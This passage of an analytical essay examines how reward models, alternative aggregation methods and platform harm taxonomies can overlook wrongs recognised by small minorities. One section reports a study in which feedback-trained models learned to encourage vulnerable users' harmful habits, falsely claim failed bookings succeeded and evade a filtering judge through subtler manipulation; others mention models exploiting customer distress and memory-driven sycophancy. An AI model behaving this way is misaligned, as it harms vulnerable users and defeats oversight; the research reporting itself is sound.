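The relevant share is the group's share of the people who rate replies on a subject, which can differ from its share of all users. A reward model scores replies to a particular prompt, and people who never write about a subject don't rate replies about it. A group that makes up 2 percent of users could be most of the people who ask about one kind of problem. In 1974, however, women who had a concept of sexual harassment would have been a small minority even of the women who asked about that kind of behavior.

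Premise 2 is therefore true when most people rating replies to similar prompts have a contrary preference, even a mild one, and the candidate replies are few or very similar. It is not true of averages in general. Many users in 1974 might well have preferred the conventional advice, since a reply about their rights at work could have seemed alarming or irrelevant, but the theorem doesn't show whether they would have.

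### What reward models learn from disagreement

Experiments can show whether real reward models also treat disputed choices as settled. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of replies. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four judges each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The judges disagreed on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers set aside cases where everyone's preference was slight or absent.

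The team trained reward models based on Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and tested them on 500 new pairs of replies from each dataset. One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's five-point ratings, combined across judges. On average, it scored the two replies 1.57 points apart when the judges agreed on a winner, 1.34 points apart when they had strong and opposite preferences, and 0.86 points apart when most of them called the pair a tie. The gap was therefore nearly as large when the judges strongly disagreed as when they agreed. Training on each judge's answer separately did not solve this problem.

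This supports the claim that a single score hides disagreement, but most of the disagreements were about taste. More than 75 percent involved factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request, and only some concerned refusals or safety. The datasets also have too few judges per pair to show much about a very small group. If 2 percent of the pool shares a view and each pair gets four random judges, about 92 percent of pairs will have no judge from that group.

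*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from Malaysia, looked at the step before training, when a developer turns people's judgments into a target. The study recruited participants from Malay, Chinese, Indian and indigenous communities, and its final data came from 20 people and 107 prompts about matters such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three replies, and three participants marked each reply as acceptable or not and gave a reason. For 85 prompts (79 percent), keeping only the most accepted reply would have discarded at least one other reply that two or more of the three participants had accepted.

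One prompt concerned the use of Malay in a private company. All three participants accepted a reply with practical advice on office communication. Two also accepted a reply that discussed the tension between national identity and business practice, but a single-winner rule would keep only the practical advice. Chua and colleagues argue that asking people to choose one reply can create the appearance of a consensus, which a developer then reports as a finding.

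The 79 percent of prompts with two or more majority-supported replies is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65 percent of all replies, and if they had done so at random, the figure would have been about 80 percent. Their written reasons are therefore better evidence of shared points of view. The researchers call the study a diagnostic, not a survey of Malaysia, and they trained no reward model. A reward model scores every reply, so a language model trained with it can still produce a reply that narrowly loses, unless optimization is strong.

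The study also concerns discarded majorities, since every reply it counted had the support of at least two people in three. A rule that drops these replies would also drop one that only 2 percent accept, but the study did not measure what happens to such a reply. Neither experiment directly tests premise 2 for a wrong that only a few people recognize, so the argument there depends on the theorem and on whether its conditions hold.

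### Estimating disagreement instead of one score

Researchers have proposed several ways to preserve disagreement. These methods differ in what the developer must already know, which matters a great deal when a concept is new.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model estimates a range of scores for each reply. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another predicts the probability of each of ten score levels. The spread of scores represents differences between people or standards, and does not shrink to zero as more data arrive. The developer doesn't have to know which groups exist or what they disagree about.

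To test the method, the team used an Anthropic dataset in which some choices were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. GPT‑3.5 relabeled half of the data by the opposite standard so that the subject of a prompt would not reveal the standard, and the reward model was not given this information. The mean-and-variance version of the method detected that something was missing. The text of the replies accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores when all labels were about helpfulness, 77 percent when all were about harmlessness, and only 53 percent when the two were mixed.

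It also offered some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful replies. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data ranked the harmful reply higher on 25 percent of jailbreak prompts. The version with ten score levels did so on 13 percent when the team used the first percentile of each reply's estimated scores. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

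A standard behind 2 percent of the labels is much harder to detect than two standards that each supply half. In the mean-and-variance version, A wins 98 percent of comparisons if its average lead is about 2.05 times the combined spread. A large lead with a wide spread fits that result as well as a small lead with a narrow one, so the model needs other comparisons to infer whether A is controversial. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a version of the method scored 0.55 on one dataset and 0.57 on the other at distinguishing strongly disputed pairs from agreed ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their own improved versions scored between 0.58 and 0.65, and ordinary reward models scored slightly below chance.

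If the estimates were perfect, the first percentile of A's scores would fall within the unhappy 2 percent, and a cautious developer would avoid A. The same cutoff would miss a group that made up half a percent of users. It would also protect 2 percent of users who hate exclamation marks just as much, because the estimated spread shows that people disagree but not what they disagree about. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers examine disputed replies before launch, which could let a person see the complaint. In 1974, that person would have seen that some users disliked advice to avoid a supervisor, and would have had to work out why.

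### Putting the worst-off group first

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes training a separate reward model for each group of people, then choosing the language model whose lowest group reward is highest, after subtracting the usual penalty for departing from the starting model. Group size no longer matters, so 2 percent of users can have as much influence as 98 percent. This directly addresses the complaint that averaging lets large groups outvote small ones.

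It does not settle the example, however, because comparisons show only the difference between a group's scores for two replies. They don't fix the zero point of the group's scale, and the lowest reward depends on that zero point. Suppose each group's reward model scores the group's preferred reply one point above the other. Ignoring the penalty, the result is as follows.

| Choice of zero point | Majority's scores for A and B | Minority's scores for A and B | Best model by the worst-off rule |
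|---|---|---|---|
| B is 0 for both groups | 1 and 0 | −1 and 0 | Always gives B |
| A is 0 for both groups | 0 and −1 | 0 and 1 | Always gives A |
| Each group's average is 0 | 0.5 and −0.5 | −0.5 and 0.5 | Gives each half the time |

The developer has to decide what counts as doing equally well for different people, and how the minority fares depends on that decision. With the zero point in the first row, the rule protects the women who object to the usual advice. It would also protect any other group of 2 percent that the developer had given a reward model, whether or not its complaint had merit.

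The method also requires users to be divided into groups. *MaxMin-RLHF* describes how to solve the problem directly if the developer has each group's reward. Otherwise, the developer has to infer the groups from patterns in users' choices. *MPO* (2025) describes the approach as a set of K reward models, where the developer picks K. If K is small, the models would probably reflect the largest divisions among users. If most disagreement is about length and format, as in Zhang and colleagues' data, the developer may get one group that likes short replies and another that likes long ones.

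Demographic records would help only partly. Suppose the company of 1974 had a reward model for women. It would average the choices of the few women who objected to the usual advice with those of the many who found it reasonable. The objectors' share might rise from 2 percent to 4 percent, but the other women would still outvote them.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that lets a developer decide whose judgment should count. A model is trained on examples labeled by people from different groups, and learns to predict how each of these people would judge a new example. The developer then allocates seats on a jury to people with specified characteristics. The system repeatedly draws jurors to fill those seats, predicts their verdicts and averages them for each jury. The final result is the median of the juries' averages.

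If all twelve jurors are drawn at random, a group that makes up 2 percent of the pool would have no one on about 78 percent of juries. A developer who reserved three seats for the group would raise its weight from 2 percent to 25 percent. The weighting is then a visible choice, and anyone who disagrees with the outcome can argue about how the seats are assigned, whereas in an ordinary reward model the weighting depends on who happened to supply the data.

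To reserve the seats, the developer must know which characteristic to look for, and the dataset must include people who have it. This is feasible for established divisions, but a new concept divides people along lines that no one has recorded. Comparing their experiences did not change the age, sex or jobs of the women in Lin Farley's class, but it changed how they judged those experiences. A model trained on their earlier labels would keep predicting their earlier judgments until they relabeled the examples.

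A company using the method could therefore respond quickly once someone had named the wrong. After the speak-out, it could have asked some of the women who testified to label replies and then given them seats, but by then it would have learned of the problem from the women themselves.

### Changing the voting rule

If reward learning is a kind of election, developers could also use a different voting rule. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine preferences into a collective decision, offers many. *Differential Voting* (2026) builds training objectives that correspond to several of these rules, including the Copeland rule and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that conflicts least with people's pairwise choices. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) aims to guarantee formal properties that voting theorists consider desirable. Halpern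 and colleagues discuss Nash learning, which does not use a single score and instead looks for a model whose replies people would prefer to those of any rival model.

These proposals make the developer's choice explicit, but they do little for the 2 percent. When there are only two replies, the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rules all pick the one that most people prefer. So does Nash learning without a penalty, since a model that always gives the majority's choice beats any model that sometimes gives the other reply. The result doesn't depend on having several people judge each pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, if only one person labels each comparison, RLHF follows pairwise majorities instead of the Borda count, but with two replies both favor the majority's choice.

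Many of these ideas are also far from everyday use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the connections between voting theory and methods such as MaxMin-RLHF and Nash learning as "preprint-level rather than settled practice". An and Du say it is an open problem who should choose the properties a learned voting rule must have and how others could contest that choice.

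Random dictatorship, a rule discussed in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), does preserve small shares. It picks a person at random and follows that person's preference. Nobody can gain by misreporting, and the developer doesn't have to identify any group or know what people disagree about. In the example, users would get B 2 percent of the time, no matter how strongly the developer would otherwise have optimized.

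Giving reply B 2 percent of the time matches the minority's share of the votes but does little to help its members. A woman who asked about her supervisor would get B, the better reply, only one time in fifty, and someone who had no use for it would get it just as often. Pooled comparisons of the two replies show only that 98 percent of people prefer A. To give B to the people who need it, a developer has to know who is asking. To give B to everyone because the minority is right, the developer has to know why the minority objects to A.

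## When a small group of users does change a model's behavior

Even when a developer doesn't know who is asking, the conversation often contains clues, such as mentions of a job, debts or a divorce, and a language model can use them to answer different kinds of users differently. The theorem about the Borda count applies to context hidden from the reward model. If the women who object to the usual advice also write differently from other users, training can lower the score of that advice in their conversations alone, so the majority need not outvote them.

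This works better when the clue is rare among other users. Suppose that 2 percent of users share an objection, and that 90 percent of them mention something that only 1 percent of other users mention. In 10,000 conversations, the clue appears in 180 from the group and 98 from everyone else. If all users are equally likely to rate, the group supplies 65 percent of the ratings in conversations with the clue. If 5 percent of other users mention the same thing, the group's share drops to 27 percent.

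### A simulation with 2 percent of users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a group this small can change a model's behavior. The researchers trained Llama‑3‑8B‑Instruct, a small model from that year, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote tens of thousands of opening situations, and another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, and trained the model on these labels with a version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. They then repeated the cycle with the updated model.

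In the first experiments, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win a good rating from them.

| Conversation | What raised the rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user seeks support with a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft | Support for the harmful desire | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | No mention of the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
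| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good experience after doing it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The original model had behaved well in nearly all these conversations, except some about trying something harmful. Within a few rounds of training, it began giving harmful replies. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was considering taking medication from work to sell, and the trained model called her plan clever. Similar training also increased harmful behavior in Google's Gemma‑2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

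The team then made most users in the support conversations resistant to manipulation. User profiles described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers saw little sign that the effect would fade if the group were even smaller.

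The model could pick out the group without a meaningful description of it. In follow-up tests where half the users were gameable, the researchers varied the clues that set them apart. When gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned the harmful behavior faster than when profiles described gameable users as gullible, perhaps because that word made it more careful. With no profile and only subtle differences between the messages, it had trouble telling users apart after one message but not after two. When the opening messages were identical, it had to rely on what users wrote next, and it gave harmful replies in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with others.

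These results contradict premise 2 as a general claim about training. They also suggest that a missing concept need not prevent a change in behavior, since the model could respond to a favorite color without any information about why the color mattered.

### Why the safeguards often failed

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harmful behavior. One was to mix standard safety data into the training data. Even when safety data made up 75 percent of the mix, it reduced the harm only slightly, although the model scored better on safety tests.

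The other was to have GPT‑4o‑mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped but also led to subtler manipulation. In the booking conversations, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged people from booking at all. The judge had access to the failed booking and instructions to treat hiding errors as deception, but it still missed many of these replies. In the support and political conversations, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

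Targeting a small group also makes the behavior harder to detect. The model trained with 2 percent gameable users scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. An A/B test could even favor such a model, because the targeted users would be pleased and everyone else would notice no change.

The simulation made learning easier than it would be in a live product. One language model, following fixed instructions, supplied the ratings. An eighth of all conversations received a label, while Google's programmers rated only 0.6 percent of turns. Some situations were artificial, such as a booking tool that always failed. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, not how often it does. They add that the 2 percent result requires only a few real users to resemble the simulated ones.

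### Evidence from real users and newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the 2 percent experiment with real users. Deliberately training a chatbot to exploit vulnerable people would be hard to justify, and the original team cites both ethical concerns and cost. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to mislead human judges on factual and coding questions. But those models had no information about individual judges, so they could learn only tricks that worked on judges in general.

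Meta tested training on users' live heart reactions, and the gains were largest in emotional conversations. Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. But Han and colleagues didn't test whether the model treated vulnerable users differently. The gains may just mean that a cheerful tone pleases people most in emotional conversations.

Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user was severely vulnerable in about 1 in 300 real conversations with Claude. Conversations with stronger signs of vulnerability also tended to have more potential to distort the user's beliefs, judgments or actions. The study observed models that were already trained, so it can't show whether training on feedback contributed to this pattern.

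*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models use such clues when a business gives them a reason to. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The model recommended the refund in all 20 trials before a hidden instruction told it to promote the voucher. It then gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher. Twelve of 15 models used customers' distress or money trouble in this way, while GPT‑6.1 Sol promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1 percent of replies. Because the models were following an instruction, the study shows that many can exploit what a customer discloses, but it doesn't show that user ratings would teach them to.

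Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained models on equal amounts of synthetic Democratic and Republican feedback, with the user's party stated in every example. Mistral‑7B then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19 to 24 percent of new survey questions, but Qwen2.5‑1.5B did so for only 3 to 4 percent. The team trained each model only once, and neither party was a small minority. Even so, Qwen's result suggests that a model may make little use of information about who the user is, even when it is stated outright.

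Without such labels, pooling had the effect premise 2 predicts. In a separate test, the researchers trained one copy of a smaller model on mostly Democratic feedback and another on mostly Republican feedback. The copies disagreed on 31.9 percent of questions. When the researchers instead trained both on the general population's feedback, the copies disagreed on only 3.8 percent.

### When a grievance could have the same effect

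In the 2024 simulation, the small group of gameable users changed the model's behavior by giving high ratings to encouraging replies, which training then made more common. These replies would have harmed the same users, but each support conversation ended after one reply, before they could discover the harm and complain. They would mostly have given their lowest ratings to discouraging replies, including sensible ones. The experiment therefore shows that a minority's approval can influence training, even when they approve of something harmful, but it doesn't show that a minority's grievances can.

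The method can work with a small group's grievances as well as its approval. If 2 percent of users had given low ratings to demeaning replies and high ratings to respectful ones, the model could presumably have learned to treat them with respect. For that, the grievance would have to be visible in the conversation, the users would have to rate replies consistently, and the model would already have to reply respectfully some of the time.

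The color experiment shows that a model can learn from almost any visible difference, provided that it reliably accompanies the ratings. But a user's message may not reveal what she would object to in a reply. Two women may describe the same supervisor in the same words, and only one may resent being told to avoid him. If she explains her objection afterward, the model can use her explanation in the rest of that conversation, but it won't help with the next woman's first message unless that message contains a similar clue.

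Consistent ratings are hard to get from a group that rarely rates anything. If the group received 20,000 of every million replies and rated them as often as Google's programmers, it would rate about 120, spread across every subject its members discuss. With so few ratings, a handful of approving clicks from women who thought the usual advice was kind could easily hide a pattern.

The last requirement exists because this training can only reinforce replies that the model produces. Williams and colleagues found that random variation was enough to produce replies with higher ratings in their experiments, and they suggest that the training was good at picking up subtle changes that raised the rating. A model can go from sympathy to encouragement in small steps if each step earns a slightly better rating.

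The assistant of 1974 might have given the better advice once in 10,000 replies. The group would then see it about twice in the 20,000 replies it received, and most likely nobody would rate it. The model could still improve in small steps, but it might only end up telling women more gently to avoid their supervisors.

Written feedback can help a model find a reply that it would rarely produce by chance. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), models revised replies with and without the user's feedback, and the revisions that used it fixed the problem significantly more often. But when the model could not have made the correction without the feedback, language models acting as judges often chose a worse reply over the corrected one. A company that used such a judge to select training examples could discard the reply the user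 had asked for.

### The case for learning personal preferences

Personalization removes some of these obstacles, because the assistant can remember a user's objections from one conversation to the next. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on averaged preferences serves an average user who may not exist. A person with unusual preferences about formality, detail and style gets a model that matches none of them. If the model adapted to each user, she argues, people with minority preferences would be much better served and nobody else would be worse off.

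An assistant that remembered a student's family income could tell her about the Pell Grant without mentioning it to students who can't use it. The woman of 1974 could also get better advice without having to persuade the company, or 98 percent of its users, that she was right.

Some critics of personalization object that current models already satisfy most people. Gârbacea answers that satisfied users have never tried a personalized model, and that a high average can hide people whom the model consistently serves badly. She also considers the computing demands manageable. A developer can train a small add-on for each user instead of a whole model, and one existing system serves thousands of these add-ons from a single graphics processor. A developer can also put the user's stated preferences into the prompt, which requires no training. She reports that personalized models outperform others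 by 15 to 30 percent on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized writing and other tasks.

Memory can also make a model too agreeable. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants with memory defer to a user's false statements, invented memories or exaggerated claims about values. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that stored user profiles tended to increase agreement, but not in Llama 4 Scout. An assistant that learned to take the woman's side might therefore simply be agreeing with its user, and it might agree with her supervisor just as readily.

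### Satisfying a complainant and accepting a moral claim

Cornell refused to transfer Carmita Wood. A transfer would have freed her from the professor, but the next woman at her desk would have had to put up with him. A personalized assistant offers a similar remedy, because it would give better advice to the woman who complained but keep telling others to avoid their supervisors.

Personalized replies may be all she wants from a chatbot. But if she believes that the usual advice wrongs women in her position, she is making a claim about how the assistant should treat anyone who asks the same question. A company can satisfy her by changing its replies to her until she stops objecting, but to accept her claim it would also have to change its replies to women who have never complained. Personalization could make the wrong harder to detect, because she would stop clicking thumbs down and the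 average rating would rise.

When a model learns from clues in the conversation, the change can help people other than the user who complained, depending on which clue the model uses. If it learns to give better advice whenever a user describes unwanted touching at work, every woman who describes it will benefit. But it might instead learn to give that advice only to users who sound like feminists, which would be catering to an opinion. A model trained on ratings from 1974 would probably have learned the second behavior, because many women who described the touching might have found the usual advice reasonable, and the few who objected would have differed from them mainly in their views and vocabulary.

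A defender of personalization can reply that it was never meant to settle moral claims. Gârbacea would let users choose the style, tone and level of detail, but would keep the same standards for everyone on factual accuracy, safety and harm to other people. She puts subjects that involve values in between, and would require safeguards for them. She wants these limits to be decided through open deliberation, and wants users to be able to contest them.

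The defender can add that personal adjustments help while a wider dispute continues. Eleven years passed between the speak-out in Ithaca and the Supreme Court's ruling, and women who needed advice in those years could not wait for everyone to agree. A personal adjustment also limits the damage if the complaint is mistaken, at least when the reply affects only the user. It might also preserve evidence that averaging would lose. Gârbacea wants preference profiles that people can read and audit, and an auditor who found the same unusual request in forty profiles might ask why.

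This is a good case for personalization as a temporary remedy, but someone still has to recognize which requests are about more than personal preference. Pooling everyone's feedback doesn't avoid that decision because, as Törnberg and colleagues note, a shared standard requires someone to decide when minority claims deserve protection from majority preferences. If the assistant mistook the woman's complaint for a request for a warmer tone, an auditor who read her profile would find only a preference about style, which personalization is supposed to accommodate.

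## Fixed harm categories and complaints that fit none of them

An auditor who mistakes the woman's complaint for a preference about style makes the kind of error that the argument's third premise predicts. Users who write to the company can give their reasons, but sorting their messages into existing categories may discard those reasons.

Trust-and-safety teams at large online services sort harmful content, and reports about it, into a fixed list of categories called a harm taxonomy. The best-documented cases come from social media, where users report one another's posts. Chatbot users report the company's own product, so the company has more control over the remedy but may be less willing to find fault.

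### One complaint from form to statistics

Suppose the company behind the assistant of 1974 receives 200,000 written reports a month, and forty of them come from women who object that the assistant treated a supervisor's touching as something for them to manage.

*What is a flag for?* (Crawford and Gillespie, 2014) compares the report buttons, or flags, of several social media and news sites. Users of the video service Vine had a single button and were never asked for a reason. Flickr users could only object that a photo had the wrong rating, so someone who thought it should not be on the site at all had no way to say so. YouTube offered menus, submenus and a 500-character text box. Even the longer menus left little room to express how serious a matter was or to dispute the rules themselves, and users learned to fit their complaints to the available categories.

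Complaints can fit poorly into the available categories. When a Facebook user posted a still of two men kissing from the British soap *EastEnders*, other users flagged it as graphic sexual content. Facebook removed the picture, then restored it and apologized after critics pointed out that kisses between men and women stayed up. The people who flagged it presumably objected to something the reporting menu didn't list and chose the nearest category, which in this case gave their complaint more force than it deserved.

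The heading also determines how soon anyone reads the report. According to Crawford and Gillespie, YouTube immediately reviewed reports of sexual content involving minors, because the law obliges platforms to report such material. It might also put graphic nudity ahead of drug abuse. A reviewer employed by the site or a contractor then approved the report, denied it or escalated it to the policy team. Reviewers are meant to escalate reports they are unsure about, but they are rarely unsure about a complaint that matches no rule, because "no violation" is a clear answer.

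Some systems have discouraged reviewers from disagreeing with the majority. The online game League of Legends let experienced players judge reports of bad behavior and gave them points for voting with the majority. Players who consistently voted against it gradually lost access to the reporting process.

Finally, the company acts on the reports it upholds. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of people who flag posts, lists removing the post and banning the account as examples of sanctions. Neither would help the forty women, because only the person who asked sees the assistant's reply, and the women object to how it answers everyone who asks.

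In this invented month, their reports might fare as follows.

| Heading the user picks | All reports | Reports from the forty | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong information | 120,000 | 14 | Closed, because the advice matches current legal opinion |
| Offensive tone | 60,000 | 12 | Upheld, and engineers make the tone warmer |
| Sexual content | 15,000 | 9 | Closed, because the reply contains none |
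| Other | 5,000 | 5 | Nobody reads them |

The reviewer who closes the first group of complaints is applying the rule correctly. A federal court had just ruled against Paulette Barnes. Reports about tone lead to the wrong change, and the women may stop complaining because the same advice now sounds kinder.

The company's monthly statistics have no category for the problem. A manager who wondered whether the assistant mishandled such questions could look up sexual content and find nine rejected reports, which would suggest that users were flagging harmless replies. Only someone who already knew that the forty complaints belonged together would see them as evidence of a problem.

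Official figures can be far too low even for harms that fit an existing category. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) had people check 1,000 random posts from Bluesky, a social network. The reviewers judged 2.7 percent unsafe, while Bluesky's own system had labeled 0.6 percent. They also checked 1,000 unlabeled posts chosen because they resembled labeled ones, and judged 34.6 percent unsafe. The reviewers used Bluesky's categories, so the gap mostly reflects missed violations of existing rules and doesn't measure how much harm falls outside those rules.

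### What a missing heading does to the person reporting

*Classification and Its Consequences for Online Harassment* (Blackwell, Dimond and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 18 users of HeartMob, a support site built by and for people who suffer severe harassment online. To submit a case, users chose the type of harassment and its apparent motive from drop-down lists, and a moderator then approved it. Several people found it comforting when someone accepted their experience as harassment.

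Other users could not find a category on the lists that fit their case. A 43-year-old HeartMob user had lost several job opportunities because a former associate had posted defamatory claims about him. He struggled to find the right checkbox and concluded that most people would not count his case as online harassment. Fricker's Joe had the same trouble with the police form but remained sure of what was happening to him, while the HeartMob user began to doubt it and said that attacks on gay and lesbian people mattered more than his own troubles. Another member, who had joined to support LGBT users, found none of their stories in the queue.

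Rejected reports also discouraged further reporting. A writer spent several hours reporting tweets to Twitter and estimated that the company treated fewer than 10 percent as threatening. It considered sexual insults acceptable if they contained no threat. She decided that reporting was pointless. PEN America's *Shouting into the Void* takes its title from how writers and journalists describe reporting abuse. If people like this writer give up, the company receives fewer reports and its statistics improve, although the abuse continues.

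Eighteen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. Most of the participants were white, and people who join a support site are likely to have had worse experiences with platforms than other users. The study does show that a form can affect a complaint before anyone files it, because users take the list of options as a guide to which wrongs count.

### What ends up under "other"

Any list of categories leaves some cases out. In their 1999 book on classification, *Sorting Things Out*, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star gave much attention to residual categories, such as "other" and "not elsewhere classified". They argued that every category favors one point of view and silences another, which they considered inescapable and "not bad, but dangerous".

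The early years of the AIDS epidemic show the danger of fixed categories. Investigators associated the disease with gay men, and for several years they had no proper category for patients who had caught it from a blood transfusion or while working in health care. These patients' cases were recorded, but nobody could classify them.

An "other" category can also be useful. In the invented month, the forty women sent 5 of the 5,000 reports under "other", or 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 5,000 of all reports. If all forty had chosen "other", their reports would have made up about 1 in 126 under that heading. A staff member who read a few hundred of these each month would probably notice a pattern within a couple of months. Complaints that fit no specific category are therefore better filed under "other" than under a plausible but wrong heading, provided the form has a text box and someone reads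 what users write in it.

Adding options to the form doesn't ensure that the company will keep them separate when it sorts the answers. In 2014, Facebook added 56 choices to a gender field that had offered only "male" and "female", and by 2017 it had 71, including one that users could fill in themselves. Blackwell and colleagues note that Facebook still sells advertising by gender, so users may not know how the company sorts their answers. A report form can have the same weakness if the company offers users thirty reasons and combines them into six before counting.

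### Comparing the lists

Harm taxonomies differ in length and purpose. *AILuminate*, a benchmark published by the industry consortium MLCommons, tests chatbots with prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It has twelve hazard categories, grouped into physical, non-physical and contextual hazards. Bluesky mainly uses nine labels, and an outside company's software applies six of them automatically. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced prewritten policies for products that teenagers use. The last column gives the heading closest to the forty women's complaint.

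| List | Categories | Closest heading |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Crimes (violent, nonviolent and sex-related: three categories), sexual exploitation of children, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm and suicide, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content, specialized advice | Specialized advice |
| Bluesky's main labels | Porn, sexual, figurative, nudity, graphic media, self-harm, rude, intolerance, threat | Rude |
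| OpenAI's teen policies | Graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, romantic or violent roleplay, age-restricted goods | None |
| WordPress report menu, 2014 | Mature content, abusive content, self-harm or suicide, copyright infringement | Abusive content |

All of these lists describe what a text or picture contains, but the women are objecting to the reply's assumption that the touching is theirs to deal with. "Specialized advice" comes closest because it covers legal advice, but a reviewer using that category would ask whether the advice was legally sound.

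According to the AI Alliance, the twelve AILuminate hazards focus on activities usually illegal in most jurisdictions. This is a sensible basis for a standard that companies in many countries are supposed to share, but it also means that a wrong will tend to enter such a list after the law recognizes it, which took years of lawsuits in the case of sexual harassment.

A complaint can also fit several headings. If someone publishes a sexual picture of a former partner without her consent, the complaint could fall under AILuminate's categories for sex-related crimes, sexual content or privacy. Blackwell and colleagues class this act as a form of doxing, the publication of someone's private information. The choice of heading affects what a reviewer looks for. Under a rule about sexual content, the reviewer checks how much the picture shows. But the wrong lies in the missing consent, which a reviewer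 can't see in the image, since a picture that its subject agreed to share may look exactly the same.

### Caste on Facebook and rape threats on Twitter

In 2018, Equality Labs, a South Asian American human rights group, spent four months testing how Facebook handled reports in India. The Wire's *Facebook's Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules in India* describes a team of 20 researchers that included Muslims and Dalits, whom the caste system places at the bottom. Of the posts they surveyed, 13 percent were casteist. The News Minute's *FB does little to curb hate speech against Muslims, Dalits, minorities* reports that Facebook was most likely to remove violent posts and least likely to remove casteist ones.

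The researchers found that Facebook was using several versions of its report form. Only one offered "social caste" as a reason, and they could not get it to appear again. Thenmozhi Soundararajan, the group's director, told BuzzFeed News that leaving out an option for casteist hate speech was negligent. When BuzzFeed News asked how many of Facebook's reviewers focused on India or were proficient in Indian languages, Facebook did not answer directly but said that its team supported most of the country's official languages.

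Facebook's hate speech policy now names caste as a protected characteristic, but reviewers may still fail to recognize violations. *Online caste-hate speech* (Kain, Narayan and colleagues, 2021) explains that casteist abuse often invokes ideas of purity and pollution. A reviewer who did not know this could mistake a remark about a Dalit cook's unclean hands for a complaint about hygiene. The report, which draws on interviews with 12 scholars and activists, still described social media as a site of caste discrimination more than two years after Equality Labs published its findings.

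The missing option can explain only part of what Equality Labs found. Naya Daur's *Facebook's inability to curb hate speech is disproportionately harming India's Muslims* (2019) cites a Vice News report that 93 percent of the hate speech posts the group flagged stayed up. Many of these posts attacked Muslims, and religion is a standard heading in hate speech rules. Too few reviewers, or reviewers who couldn't read the language, would have produced much the same result. Casteist posts fared worst, which fits the third premise, but the group chose which posts to flag, so its figures may not reflect Facebook's overall record.

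A British case moved much faster. In July 2013, Caroline Criado-Perez won a campaign to put Jane Austen on a banknote and then received a flood of rape threats on Twitter. She told the company that its complaint procedure could not cope with abuse on that scale. More than 120,000 people signed a petition for a review of Twitter's policies, and members of Parliament took up the matter. Twitter then hired more staff to handle reports and added a button for reporting individual tweets. Crawford and Gillespie write that within weeks white supremacists were using the button to shut down feminists' accounts.

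In both cases the people affected had a word for the wrong, since caste is centuries old and a rape threat can be understood without a new concept. But the form had no category for their complaint, and they drew attention to this through a petition, a published study and the press. Reports submitted through the form could not have revealed the gap, because a form without a category produces no count of the people who needed it. Criado-Perez probably succeeded quickly in large part because politicians and journalists in London understood at once what was wrong. Dalit users had to explain their complaint to a company in California, and the assistant's forty users would have had to explain theirs to nearly everyone.

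### The case for fixed lists

A company that abandoned its list would not necessarily treat the forty women better. Reviewers without fixed categories would rely on their own sense of what is wrong, and many reviewers in 1974 would have sympathized with the supervisor. Some of Facebook's users sincerely thought that a kiss between two men was obscene. A written rule gives users something to cite when they contest a decision, as critics did when they asked why Facebook removed only some kisses.

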